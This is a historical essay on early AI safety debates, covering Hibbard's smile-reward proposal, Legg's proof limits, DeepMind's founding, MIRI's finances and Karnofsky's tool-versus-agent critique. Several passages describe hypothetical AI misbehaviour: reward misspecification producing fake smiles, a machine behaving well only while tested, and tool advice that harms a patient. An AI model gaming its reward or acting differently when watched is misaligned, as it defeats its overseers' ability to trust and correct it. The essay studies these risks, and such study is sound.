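The institute's defenders answered on LessWrong that Friendly AI had never meant perfect certainty. One argued that informal safety measures are much harder to get right than they sound, and that many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working had no chance. The institute's concern with proof came from a narrower problem: a small risk of corrupting an AI's goals in each rewrite adds up over a million rewrites. Goertzel's objection from physics does not weaken that argument, because a proof can remove one source of error without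 removing them all. His objection about the goal does weaken it, because a proof that an AI will keep its goal is of little use if the goal is wrong.

Goertzel also claimed that Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil rejected the Scary Idea. A LessWrong reader asked for evidence about Bostrom, who had been warning about badly programmed superintelligence since 2002 and would soon speak at Oxford on "the control problem". But Bostrom could have been worried about disaster without thinking it highly likely. At his institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate for extinction through superintelligent AI before 2100 was 5%. That figure includes the chance that nobody builds one by then, so it does not directly test Goertzel's claim.

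Relations stayed friendly. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, began by listing beliefs they shared, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. One reader could not see how Goertzel could find it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value, yet see no reason for alarm. Another replied that the remaining difference was technical. Goertzel thought an AI could turn out well even if its makers understood its goals only roughly, while the institute thought they would need to understand them far more precisely. Goertzel (2015) was still arguing the point in *Superintelligence*, which reviewed the case made in Bostrom's book of the same name alongside Yudkowsky's collected essays.

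### Hibbard and the smiling faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed making the happiness in people's faces and voices the basic motive of intelligent machines. He wanted such emotions to replace laws for machines. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and value actions by those predictions. His proposal is an example of the rough method that Goertzel favored and Yudkowsky feared.

Yudkowsky attacked the idea on the SL4 list in May 2003. In a message that Hibbard quoted in his answer, he wrote that a drug that made everyone look blissful would satisfy such a machine, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He described "A nice, invisible, silent kill" in which the machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it would lose the fight.

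The 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* used Hibbard's article as its example of a technical failure, and replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that he had never proposed using a neural network like the one in the chapter's story about tanks. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, so a tiny picture would not fool it. He added that in 2004 he had replaced his proposal with one in which the machine keeps learning what happiness is.

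Yudkowsky answered on 6 June 2006. He said he had singled out Hibbard partly because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal while others had only discussed it in emails and conversation. He offered to link to any rebuttal in a footnote. He then argued that the tank story illustrates a general problem with learning from examples. A network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake as the army's network, because the mistake is foolish only compared with what the programmers intended. He wrote that the AI does not look over its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing, because the AI "*is* the code."

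In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Hibbard pointed out that existing face-recognition systems could already do better, and said the passage showed "Yudkowsky's preference for drama over reason".

An example shows why the charge of contradiction fails. Suppose trainers show a machine 500 happy people, all smiling, and 500 unhappy people, none smiling. The rules "this person is happy" and "this mouth curves upwards" both sort all 1,000 correctly, so nothing in the training favors the first. A machine that learned the second could become a superintelligence and know that a smiley face is not a person, but still value the face and use its greater intelligence to get better at producing curved mouths.

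Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. When Legg pressed him in the comments, he replied that the issue was how the machine classifies an unusual case, not whether it notices that the case is unusual. A superintelligence would know that the smile of someone with severe facial burns was exceptional, but that knowledge would not determine whether it counted the smile as good. He added that if the machine could tell smiles from happiness, Hibbard's plan would have a different problem, because it used smiles as the reward.

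The day after Yudkowsky's answer, Hibbard raised a better objection than the one about contradiction. He wrote that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive networks, and had not demonstrated a general problem. He also asked why reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, should be good enough to produce intelligence but bound to fail at friendliness. In the example above, trainers could rule out the curved-mouth rule by including unhappy people who smile. Other wrong rules might still fit the data, but Yudkowsky had not shown that the machine would always learn one of them.

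The 2004 proposal tried to deal with this by continuing the training indefinitely. One set of processes would learn to recognize people and their happiness, with corrections from the people it currently recognized. Another set would learn how to make those people happy. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the original. The difference is relevant if the machine gains power slowly, because people would see its early mistakes and correct them. But even then the design has a weak point, because if the machine began to classify mannequins as people, it would give them a say in what counts as happiness.

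Hibbard also thought the institute had neglected the danger from politics before the Singularity, and listed this first among his objections. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that Yudkowsky's extrapolated-volition proposal discounted such politics, as his earlier design had. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he seemed to consider Friendly AI a fairly easy theoretical problem and the main issue a political one. By April 2012 Hibbard and the institute had moved closer, and *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2012) records "substantial common ground" between them.

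### Legg and the limits of proof

Legg was a New Zealander who had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind and posted on SL4. In 2006, when he was a doctoral student under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in Switzerland, he doubted that anyone could prove that a powerful AI would be friendly. A theorem he published that year shows where such doubts come from, although it is about prediction rather than friendliness.

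The theorem in Legg (2006), *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, is about programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any predictor, ask it for its guess at every step, and write down the opposite digit. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting string wrong.
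2. A program that produces this string needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions. The string is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor, so a program that can learn every string up to complexity *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n*. Powerful predictors can't be simple.
3. Now suppose that some fixed set of axioms can prove, for a very large *n*, that a particular predictor learns every string up to complexity *n*. A short program could search through all the proofs until it found that predictor, and then write the string that defeats it.
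4. That program contains only the axioms, the number *n* and some instructions, so it is much shorter than *n*. The predictor should be able to learn the string, but it gets every digit wrong.

The supposed proof therefore has a false conclusion, which is impossible if the axioms are sound. So no one can prove from those axioms how good a predictor is once it exceeds a certain power. Legg concluded that this limits the use of mathematics for studying "intelligent systems in general".

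The theorem rules out proofs that a program can learn everything up to a high level of complexity, but this doesn't mean that nobody can prove an AI safe. A safety proof might instead show that a program will never change its goal, or never use a certain part of the hardware, and engineers can choose a design that makes such a proof easier. Yudkowsky and his colleagues ran into a related limit in Löb's theorem and looked for designs that would avoid it.

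### Theory first or machines first

Legg made a more practical objection in September 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness completely before building an AGI. He wrote that someone who worked without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who followed the plan was unlikely to finish first.

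Vladimir Nesov replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky rejected the division into two steps. He regarded Friendly AI as a kind of AGI research that rules out a large share of possible designs as unstable, and wrote that "Do the right thing" is "not a module, it is the AI". Legg answered that this did not change his point. He argued that the institute was one small group among many around the world, trying to solve a harder problem with fewer of the available methods, so its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future. Another reader replied that this meant "we're all doomed".

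In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky had already tried to explain why this argument about rivals appealed to AGI researchers. He suggested that they could easily imagine a headline announcing someone else's success, and that those who had started companies could imagine running out of money. He thought that killing six billion people by mistake did not feel as real to them. He had once used the argument himself, but had since concluded that he was "not being graded on a curve", and that even the best project available would be no good if it was still fatal.

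This is a claim about the researchers' motives, and it does not answer Legg's argument. If the first AGI decides the future, a perfect theory that arrives a year late changes nothing. A later commenter suggested that the theory's author did not have to win the race, because whoever finished the AGI could use the theory. But this fits poorly with Yudkowsky's claim that Friendliness is not a module, because if safety depends on the whole design, a rival could not add it at the end.

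In a 2011 interview, Legg called the problem "a bit of a chicken and egg issue." Researchers did not agree on what intelligence is, how to measure it, or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected an abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. A reader objected that understanding AGI and building one are separate activities, and that researchers could study a range of designs on paper, establish that all of them were safe, and only then experiment within that range. Goertzel had made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2008, saying that trying to understand AGI before building it was simply theoretical AI research, which many academics already did.

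The dispute over the order of work depends largely on how long AI will be advanced enough for its behavior to teach people about AGI but still weak enough for them to survive a mistake. Goertzel expected AI to approach human level gradually, which would allow years of experiments. Legg thought the people who understood the first human-level AGI would probably make it considerably smarter before it began to improve itself. After that, he said, its progress could be very fast or impossible. Yudkowsky expected a rapid rise that might begin before anyone was ready. He also expected that a machine would behave well during tests if it had reason to. The builders' plan is ordinary science if their assumptions hold, but if Yudkowsky's do, the first informative failure could be one that people do not survive.

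### From a measure of intelligence to a company

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), tried to supply one of the things he thought was missing, a definition of intelligence that applies to machines. He and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by how much reward it can earn across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

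Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, anything from a game of noughts and crosses to a stock market. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum covers all environments. Simple environments count for more. One with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32 and one with a 15-bit description 1/32,768, so the same reward adds 1,024 times as much to the score in the first as in the second.

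Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that AIXI was the only AI proposal rigorous enough that its author could not dodge criticism, and that he would have used it in his chapter if explaining it had not taken so much space. His complaint also applies to the measure. An agent can score highly by collecting whatever its environment rewards, so the score measures how capable the agent is, not whether people should want it to succeed.

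The institute's Canadian branch awarded Legg a $10,000 prize for his research. He then moved to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. According to Edge's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy, programmed the best-selling game *Theme Park* at 17, and founded a video game company before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In 2010 Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

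Legg still feared AI when he began to build it. In 2011 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He thought the problem needed much more money, but that the main obstacle was cultural, since few researchers expected AGI in their lifetimes. He also saw a danger in changing their minds, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, governments or large companies might panic in secret and start an arms race.

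### How the founders reached Thiel

DeepMind's first major investor was Peter Thiel, who was also one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to him. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where he noticed a chessboard. Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. In Business Insider's retelling, he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day. He and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

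Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, gives Legg a larger part. According to one review, *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. The programme supports this, since Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. The two versions are compatible but not fully independent, because Hassabis told the chess story to reporters and also spoke with Mallaby for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

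Hassabis says he had been preparing for the meeting for a year, so he had decided before the Summit to approach Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced them, but Hassabis might have reached Thiel another way.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, has corrected some accounts that say he funded DeepMind alongside Thiel from the start. He took no part in the first round, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, explains that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI, but refused to invest more by late 2012 because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found it bizarre that anyone could think AGI was mainstream in 2012.

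Elon Musk met Hassabis at a conference that Thiel's fund had organized. Over lunch at the rocket company SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not considered that possibility, and he bought a stake in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, according to Metz and colleagues.

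### What the founders took from the institute

All three founders were connected to Yudkowsky in different ways. Legg had argued with him for years, knew his case in detail, and agreed with him about the danger but rejected his plan. Yudkowsky influenced Legg, but only to a limited extent, because Legg's doubts about theory without a design gave him a reason to start building.

The evidence about Hassabis is thinner. He spoke at the 2010 Summit and at the January 2011 Oxford conference where Bostrom and Yudkowsky also gave talks, but so did many people who did not share the institute's views. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But the biography also reports that he thought superintelligence was more likely to be safe if a single project developed it, and that he imagined elite scientists doing so together in a secluded research center. Yudkowsky's 2004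 plan had also relied on one careful team developing it first. Hassabis could have taken the idea from Legg, the wartime Manhattan Project or the science fiction he loved, and the published accounts do not settle which.

Suleyman saw no contradiction in fearing a technology and building it. He told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the harms, not to stop or pause development. Goertzel had said much the same in 2010. The institute's contacts had therefore helped fund a company that followed the builders' plan, with far more money than OpenCog ever got from the institute's circle.

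### Safety and the sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. He changed his mind because of competition for researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher in Toronto, and two of his graduate students auctioned themselves. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis decided that a small company could not compete with such prices. The LessWrong review of the biography gives two further reasons: he disliked spending his time on fundraising, and Google credibly promised enough computing power.

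DeepMind's founders would sell the company only if nobody used its technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw its AGI technology. Google accepted both conditions and bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million.

Facebook had offered the founders more money, and accounts differ on why they refused. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to the conditions. Mallaby writes that Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not seem to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both explanations could be true, but they differ on how much safety mattered in the decision. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, and the biography says little about why the founders rejected him.

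The founders insisted on these conditions while negotiating with two of the richest companies in the world, which is the best evidence that safety affected what they did as well as what they said. But the conditions were weaker than independence would have been, because Google now owned the company that the board was supposed to oversee. The board first met on 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room at SpaceX. Before the end of the year, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who both attended, were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI.

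## Donors and budgets

The Singularity Institute and its successor MIRI spent a total of about $3.6 million in the four years before Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. A few rich individuals kept the institute going for most of its first decade. FHI relied on James Martin's school at Oxford, academic grants and a handful of private gifts.

### One couple and one salary

From April 2001 the institute could take tax-deductible donations, as Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* Its research depended on Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for Yudkowsky's fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002 Brian Atkins told supporters that personal financial problems had forced the couple to stop, though both would stay on the board. Another donor paid for four more months.

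In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) estimated that he needed about $32,000 a year to replace his salary and housing. Without new support, he would live on his savings until they ran low and then look for a job, which he said he would consider a failure.

The institute had other donations in its main fund, but because Yudkowsky was also a director, it had adopted a voluntary rule that a gift could pay for his fellowship only if the donor had released it for that purpose. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong member's review of the institute's tax returns, found the same principle in those for 2002 to 2005, which list his pay as research grants and state that no public funds went into them. The rule protected donors from a founder who might pay himself out of their gifts, but it also meant that the institute could have money in the bank and be unable to pay its main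 researcher.

Yudkowsky expected little from the big foundations. He thought most of them defined their interests too narrowly, took many months to decide, and were run by committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He wanted money from a wealthy individual, or from a small foundation whose founder could decide quickly. He was right about the source, but the money took three years to arrive. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,000, roughly enough to fund one year of the fellowship he had asked for.

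### Thiel, Tallinn, Evans and the small donors

The Singularity Institute often raised money through challenge grants, in which one donor promises to match what others give, up to a limit. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, was already advertising one in May 2004. Peter Thiel's challenge ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and had a limit of $100,000, which Timelines Wiki indicates the institute reached. Thiel's money and the donations it matched came to $200,000, about six times what the institute had owned a year earlier.

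A large donor who offers a match tells small donors that each of their dollars brings in a second one, which is true only if the large donor would otherwise have kept the money. Thiel continued to give after the challenge ended, so some of his $100,000 might have reached the institute anyway.

Most of the institute's donations in 2007 came from Thiel, who gave $125,000, Robert Zahra, who gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell, who gave $75,000. The LessWrong member who added up the gifts had expected the institute to rely on small donations from enthusiasts, and acknowledged that this guess was wrong.

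Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, a technology entrepreneur, offered the next big donation match, $125,000, in the winter of 2010–11. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, the institute said that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. This account suggests that he gave because the argument had persuaded him, although the institute was speaking to a charity evaluator it hoped to impress, and a few days of conversations in one region is not a thorough search.

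MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn, Evans and the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000 each. The list covers gifts up to 2026, so some may have reached that total after 2013. Large donors also gained a say in running the institute. By 2011 its board consisted of Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar and three major recent donors, and by 2014 Evans was its unpaid chairman.

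The institute had many small donors, and by 2012 their gifts mattered to its budget. An earlier version of the same MIRI page gives a total of 4,488 distinct donors since 2000. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, readers reported giving about $297,000 a year to the institute and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) together. If all of that had gone to the institute, it would have made up 30% of the gifts the institute received that year. At most 240 respondents had given anything, so this small group of committed, well-paid supporters gave an average of at least $1,200 each.

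### Income and spending

American charities report their finances each year on a tax return called Form 990. The institute's early returns contain mistakes. Its 2005 return shows $165,284 at the end of the year, but its 2006 return starts with $95,105. The LessWrong analysis concluded that someone had probably left expenses out of the 2005 accounts and that no money was missing. It also found that income exceeded spending in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when the institute used up a surplus from the year before.

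The figures for 2010 to 2013 come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the returns. The total for 2009 adds only gifts and Summit income, and the balance for that year follows from the 2010 figures. All amounts are in thousands of dollars:

| Year | Gifts | Summit and other services | Sales of assets | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
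| 2009 | 432 | 195 | – | 627 | – | 170 |
| 2010 | 756 | 159 | 0 | 915 | 645 | 440 |
| 2011 | 664 | 282 | 0 | 946 | 956 | 430 |
| 2012 | 1,006 | 295 | 332 | 1,634 | 1,314 | 752 |
| 2013 | 1,329 | 1 | 366 | 1,722 | 702 | 1,778 |

At the end of 2009 the institute had enough money to cover about three months of the next year's spending. At the end of 2013 it had enough for almost two years at its 2014 spending rate of $948,000 a year.

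The Singularity Summit brought in a large share of the income but paid for little research. The institute began charging for admission in 2008, and according to the LessWrong analysis, the Summit first made a surplus in 2010. Until then, gifts had to cover part of its cost. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, nearly as much as Thiel gave that year.

Most of the $698,000 from asset sales over two years probably came from Singularity University, which bought the Summit and the institute's old name in December 2012 for an undisclosed price. The institute's savings grew by about a million dollars in 2013, which fits its plan to set most of that money aside for research. Its spending fell by almost half that year because it no longer ran the Summit or the rationality workshops, which CFAR had taken over.

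### The theft

In 2009 the institute discovered that a contractor had been stealing from it. An early report of an arrest put the loss at $51,000, but the institute's 2009 tax return lists $118,803, more than a quarter of the gifts it received that year. Without the theft, it would have ended the year with about $288,000 instead of $170,000.

The institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter others. It gave board members online access to its bank accounts, and they began reviewing transactions at their monthly meetings. In 2011 it was still trying to recover the money.

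Some LessWrong readers took the theft as a bad sign. One called it "totally embarrassing" that an organization devoted to reducing risks to humanity had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary one. Another worried that people who could not guard a bank account might not be able to guard dangerous computer code. A third answered that the institute had far stricter rules for code than for money. That was an easy assurance to give, because the institute had no AI to protect. Donors were also trusting the institute to manage their money, and in 2009 it had not been watching its accounts closely enough, though this has no bearing on whether the argument about AI is right.

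### The money from Jeffrey Epstein

In his 2026 statement, Goertzel lists three gifts from the financier Jeffrey Epstein in 2009, the year after Epstein went to jail. Epstein gave the institute $2,000 for a videographer, gave $10,000 to sponsor a conference, and paid Goertzel to work on a book for six months. Goertzel believes the book payment was $50,000 but does not remember exactly. He compiled most of the list from his emails to Epstein, which the US government has released.

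Yudkowsky has also described a $50,000 gift from Epstein in 2009. He says it went to an open-source project for which the institute was the fiscal sponsor, meaning that the project used the institute's tax-exempt status so that donors could deduct their gifts. He adds that nobody at the institute noticed Epstein's name, and that because the money was not for the institute itself, nobody looked into the donor. He was writing from memory and warned that MIRI had not checked his account.

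The two men are probably describing the same payment. The year and the amount match, and Goertzel was leading OpenCog, an open-source project that the institute supported. But Goertzel remembers the $50,000 as money for a book and does not mention the institute in connection with it. The emails better support the $2,000 gift, which Goertzel says the institute received directly. Yudkowsky does not mention that gift in his explanation.

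Epstein approached MIRI again in 2016. Yudkowsky recalls trying to explain AI alignment to him on a call, without much success. According to Yudkowsky's colleagues, Epstein then offered $300,000, which MIRI turned down after looking into his past.

### FHI's money and its conditions

FHI began with a budget of about the same size. It reported £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the next. In 2008–09, about half of its budget came from Martin's school and half from private donors, who gave £231,000. That implies a total of about £460,000, or roughly $710,000, slightly more than the institute's income in 2009.

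FHI also depended on a few donors. Timelines Wiki lists its private donors that year as three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation. One philanthropist gave £161,308, 70% of the private money and about a third of the whole budget. Martin's school was far richer than FHI, which he had helped to start. In March 2009 he offered the school another $50 million if other donors would match it, and they did, but the school had many research groups to support.

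The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the school's direct funding for FHI, but the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) says the funding ended in 2015. A separate programme on future technology at the school, which Bostrom's *CV* shows him directing from 2011 to 2014, may explain the discrepancy.

FHI's funders attached different conditions to their money. Martin's school gave researchers much more freedom to choose their subjects than the EU grant for enhancement research did, but according to Sandberg, it expected them to be able to answer "so what?" about their findings, and it paid for them to advise governments. Private donors made the fewest demands, but FHI could not count on them to give again the next year, so it was hard to offer anyone a long contract.

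Because the Singularity Institute did not have to satisfy an academic funder, it could pay Yudkowsky to spend more than two years writing blog essays about how to think, which few research councils would have supported. But it had no university to vouch for its work, and it had to persuade its donors to give again every year.

### How many researchers the money could buy

FHI estimated that employing one postdoctoral researcher for two years cost about $200,000, including travel, conferences, journal fees and a share of overheads. At $100,000 per researcher per year, the institute's entire spending would have paid for six researchers in 2010, thirteen in 2012 and seven in 2013.

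From 2010 to 2012, only about a third of the institute's spending went on salaries, which had to cover managers as well as researchers. In 2013 the share rose to 43%. Salaries were modest for people who could have worked as programmers in California. The tax return lists Yudkowsky's pay for 2009 as $95,550, but the payroll company had included an extra month by mistake, so his normal salary was about $88,000. Vassar, the institute's president, received $52,083.

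The $44 million that Google bid for Hinton and his two students in late 2012 would have paid for 220 of FHI's two-year posts. MIRI's savings would not have covered one such post at the end of 2009, but would have covered eight by the end of 2013. To fill those eight, MIRI would have had to spend nothing on anything else and find eight people able to do the work.

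## GiveWell's evaluation and the change from Singularity Institute to MIRI

By 2012 the Singularity Institute was receiving about a million dollars a year in donations, and people who followed the charity evaluator GiveWell kept asking whether to donate. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, advised them not to. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it had would make an AI disaster more likely. The institute's new executive director agreed with much of what Karnofsky wrote about its management. By the end of January 2013 the institute had stopped running its conference and rationality training and had changed its name to MIRI.

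### Three leaders in eight years

In 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director, and in March 2004 the institute announced that Tyler Emerson would take the job. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and changed its official mission in 2007 from creating a Friendly AI to developing AGI that was "safe, stable, and self-modifying". Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar became president that February.

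Vassar's interests went well beyond AI. In February 2011 Jasen Murray and other staff described the institute's activities to Karnofsky, starting with Vassar's plan for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognized experts who would make sense of research on popular but confusing subjects such as diet. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic venues, and visiting fellows were studying Friendliness and what the absence of visible aliens implies for humanity's chances of colonizing the stars. The staff put total costs at about $500,000 a year. They had no immediate plans for using more money, though they thought a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

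Vassar's panel was meant to prove that the institute was good at making sense of the world. But donors who gave in 2011 to prevent an AI disaster were also paying the institute's president to plan a review of nutrition research.

Luke Muehlhauser arrived in April 2011 and became executive director that November, with no management experience. In a comment under Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he recalled phoning the institute's advisers, most of whom told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He said the improvements he had introduced, including a donor database, a strategic plan, records of what staff did, expense tracking and proper bookkeeping, all came from the book *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Someone had argued that these improvements had needed more money, but Muehlhauser disagreed and blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was embarrassing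 because the institute taught rationality. He had not been there for most of the period and relied on what he had heard, and as a new director he had some reason to dwell on his predecessors' failings.

### From a blog post to "Google Maps AGI"

GiveWell began by looking for proven, cost-effective charities that could expand. When Karnofsky announced in June 2010 that he would attend the Singularity Summit, he already doubted that the institute was a good choice for donors. In the comments on GiveWell's blog that August, he wrote that the arguments for existential-risk charities bothered him because they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the projects and the people running them. He had more faith in work that produced visible results within a few years, because its supporters could find out if they were wrong.

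In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would be hugely beneficial, but he doubted that the institute had the right team. If its staff had rare insights into AI, he argued, they should be able to use those insights to build something impressive, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that releasing general knowledge about AGI could help someone build a dangerous one. This was consistent with their beliefs, but it left outsiders with little to judge them by. They also mentioned a new supporter, Jaan Tallinn, and Karnofsky arranged to talk to him.

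The conversation began by phone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email into June. In the published transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagree mainly about whether anyone could do useful research so early. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and compared the research to looking for a cure for one's own terminal disease. Karnofsky compared it to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would turn out to be the right concepts. He said that if AI was a bomb, the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

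In the emails Karnofsky developed the idea of a "Google Maps AGI". It would take a user's goal, predict the results of possible actions and display the best plan, just as Google Maps displays a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn answered that a few extra lines of code would turn this adviser into an agent. For example, a small "master" program could repeatedly query it for the data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send that data. He added that competing groups would be reluctant to leave their machine idle while a person read its advice. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought greedy or malicious users would ignore any research on Friendliness, and well-meaning users would not need it.

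### The danger of a supposedly Friendly AI

Karnofsky posted his full critique on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Muehlhauser had read a draft and told him that his complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published long replies by September.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligence with a goal it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that the goal was Friendly. He thought switching the AI on would still carry a more than 90% chance of disaster. Wei Dai had pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty proofs of security, or correct proofs of the wrong property, after decades of practice. Karnofsky added that even with the right goal, the AI might have a mistaken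 picture of the world, and the mistake might show only after the AI had changed its surroundings. He argued that complex plans usually fail without trial and error, which this plan did not allow.

Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI was extremely hard and added some reasons of his own, including that the idea might be incoherent. But he thought not trying would be worse. If a careless project had a 99% chance of disaster and a careful one had a 90% chance, the careful one would still be much better. Karnofsky's figure therefore counts against the institute only if there is a safer alternative.

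Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He wrote that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He repeated that a proof was never meant to guarantee safety, and added that most of the work was in choosing the right thing to prove. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for wrong guesses. That concedes a good deal, because this penalty was exactly what worried Karnofsky. One reader doubted that a finite problem had to be manageable, since hackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining 14 bugs.

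### Tools and agents

The safer alternative, in Karnofsky's view, was the machine he had described to Tallinn. He now called it a "tool" and defined it by comparing two sets of instructions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would maximize some quantity, using the existing data | Explain the calculation and its likely results to the user |
| Agent | The same | Carry out the action |

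Karnofsky argued that almost all existing software could run as a tool, so people should picture AGI that way by default. He distinguished a tool from an oracle, which writers usually imagined as a confined AI with its own goals. A tool, he argued, has no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. It could also help researchers design a safe agent, and might make all earlier theory about Friendliness obsolete. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the distinction. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which people often cited to him, simply defined an AI as a system with goals.

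Yudkowsky replied that most of the difficulty lies within the two steps. No program can examine every possible action. Even for Rubik's Cube, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20. An AGI would have to use shortcuts, so its advice would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user had asked for. Explaining the advice is just as hard. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves that the resulting protein will work.

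A program designed to give advice that people understand or like can also go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky took from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program truthfully answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

This example gives the machine a goal that concerns the patient's reaction, and Karnofsky's definition rules out such goals. But a calculation with billions of steps needs a summary, and any rule for picking the most helpful summary has to take the user's reaction into account. Yudkowsky showed that a tool would not automatically be safe, but he did not show that it would be as dangerous as an agent.

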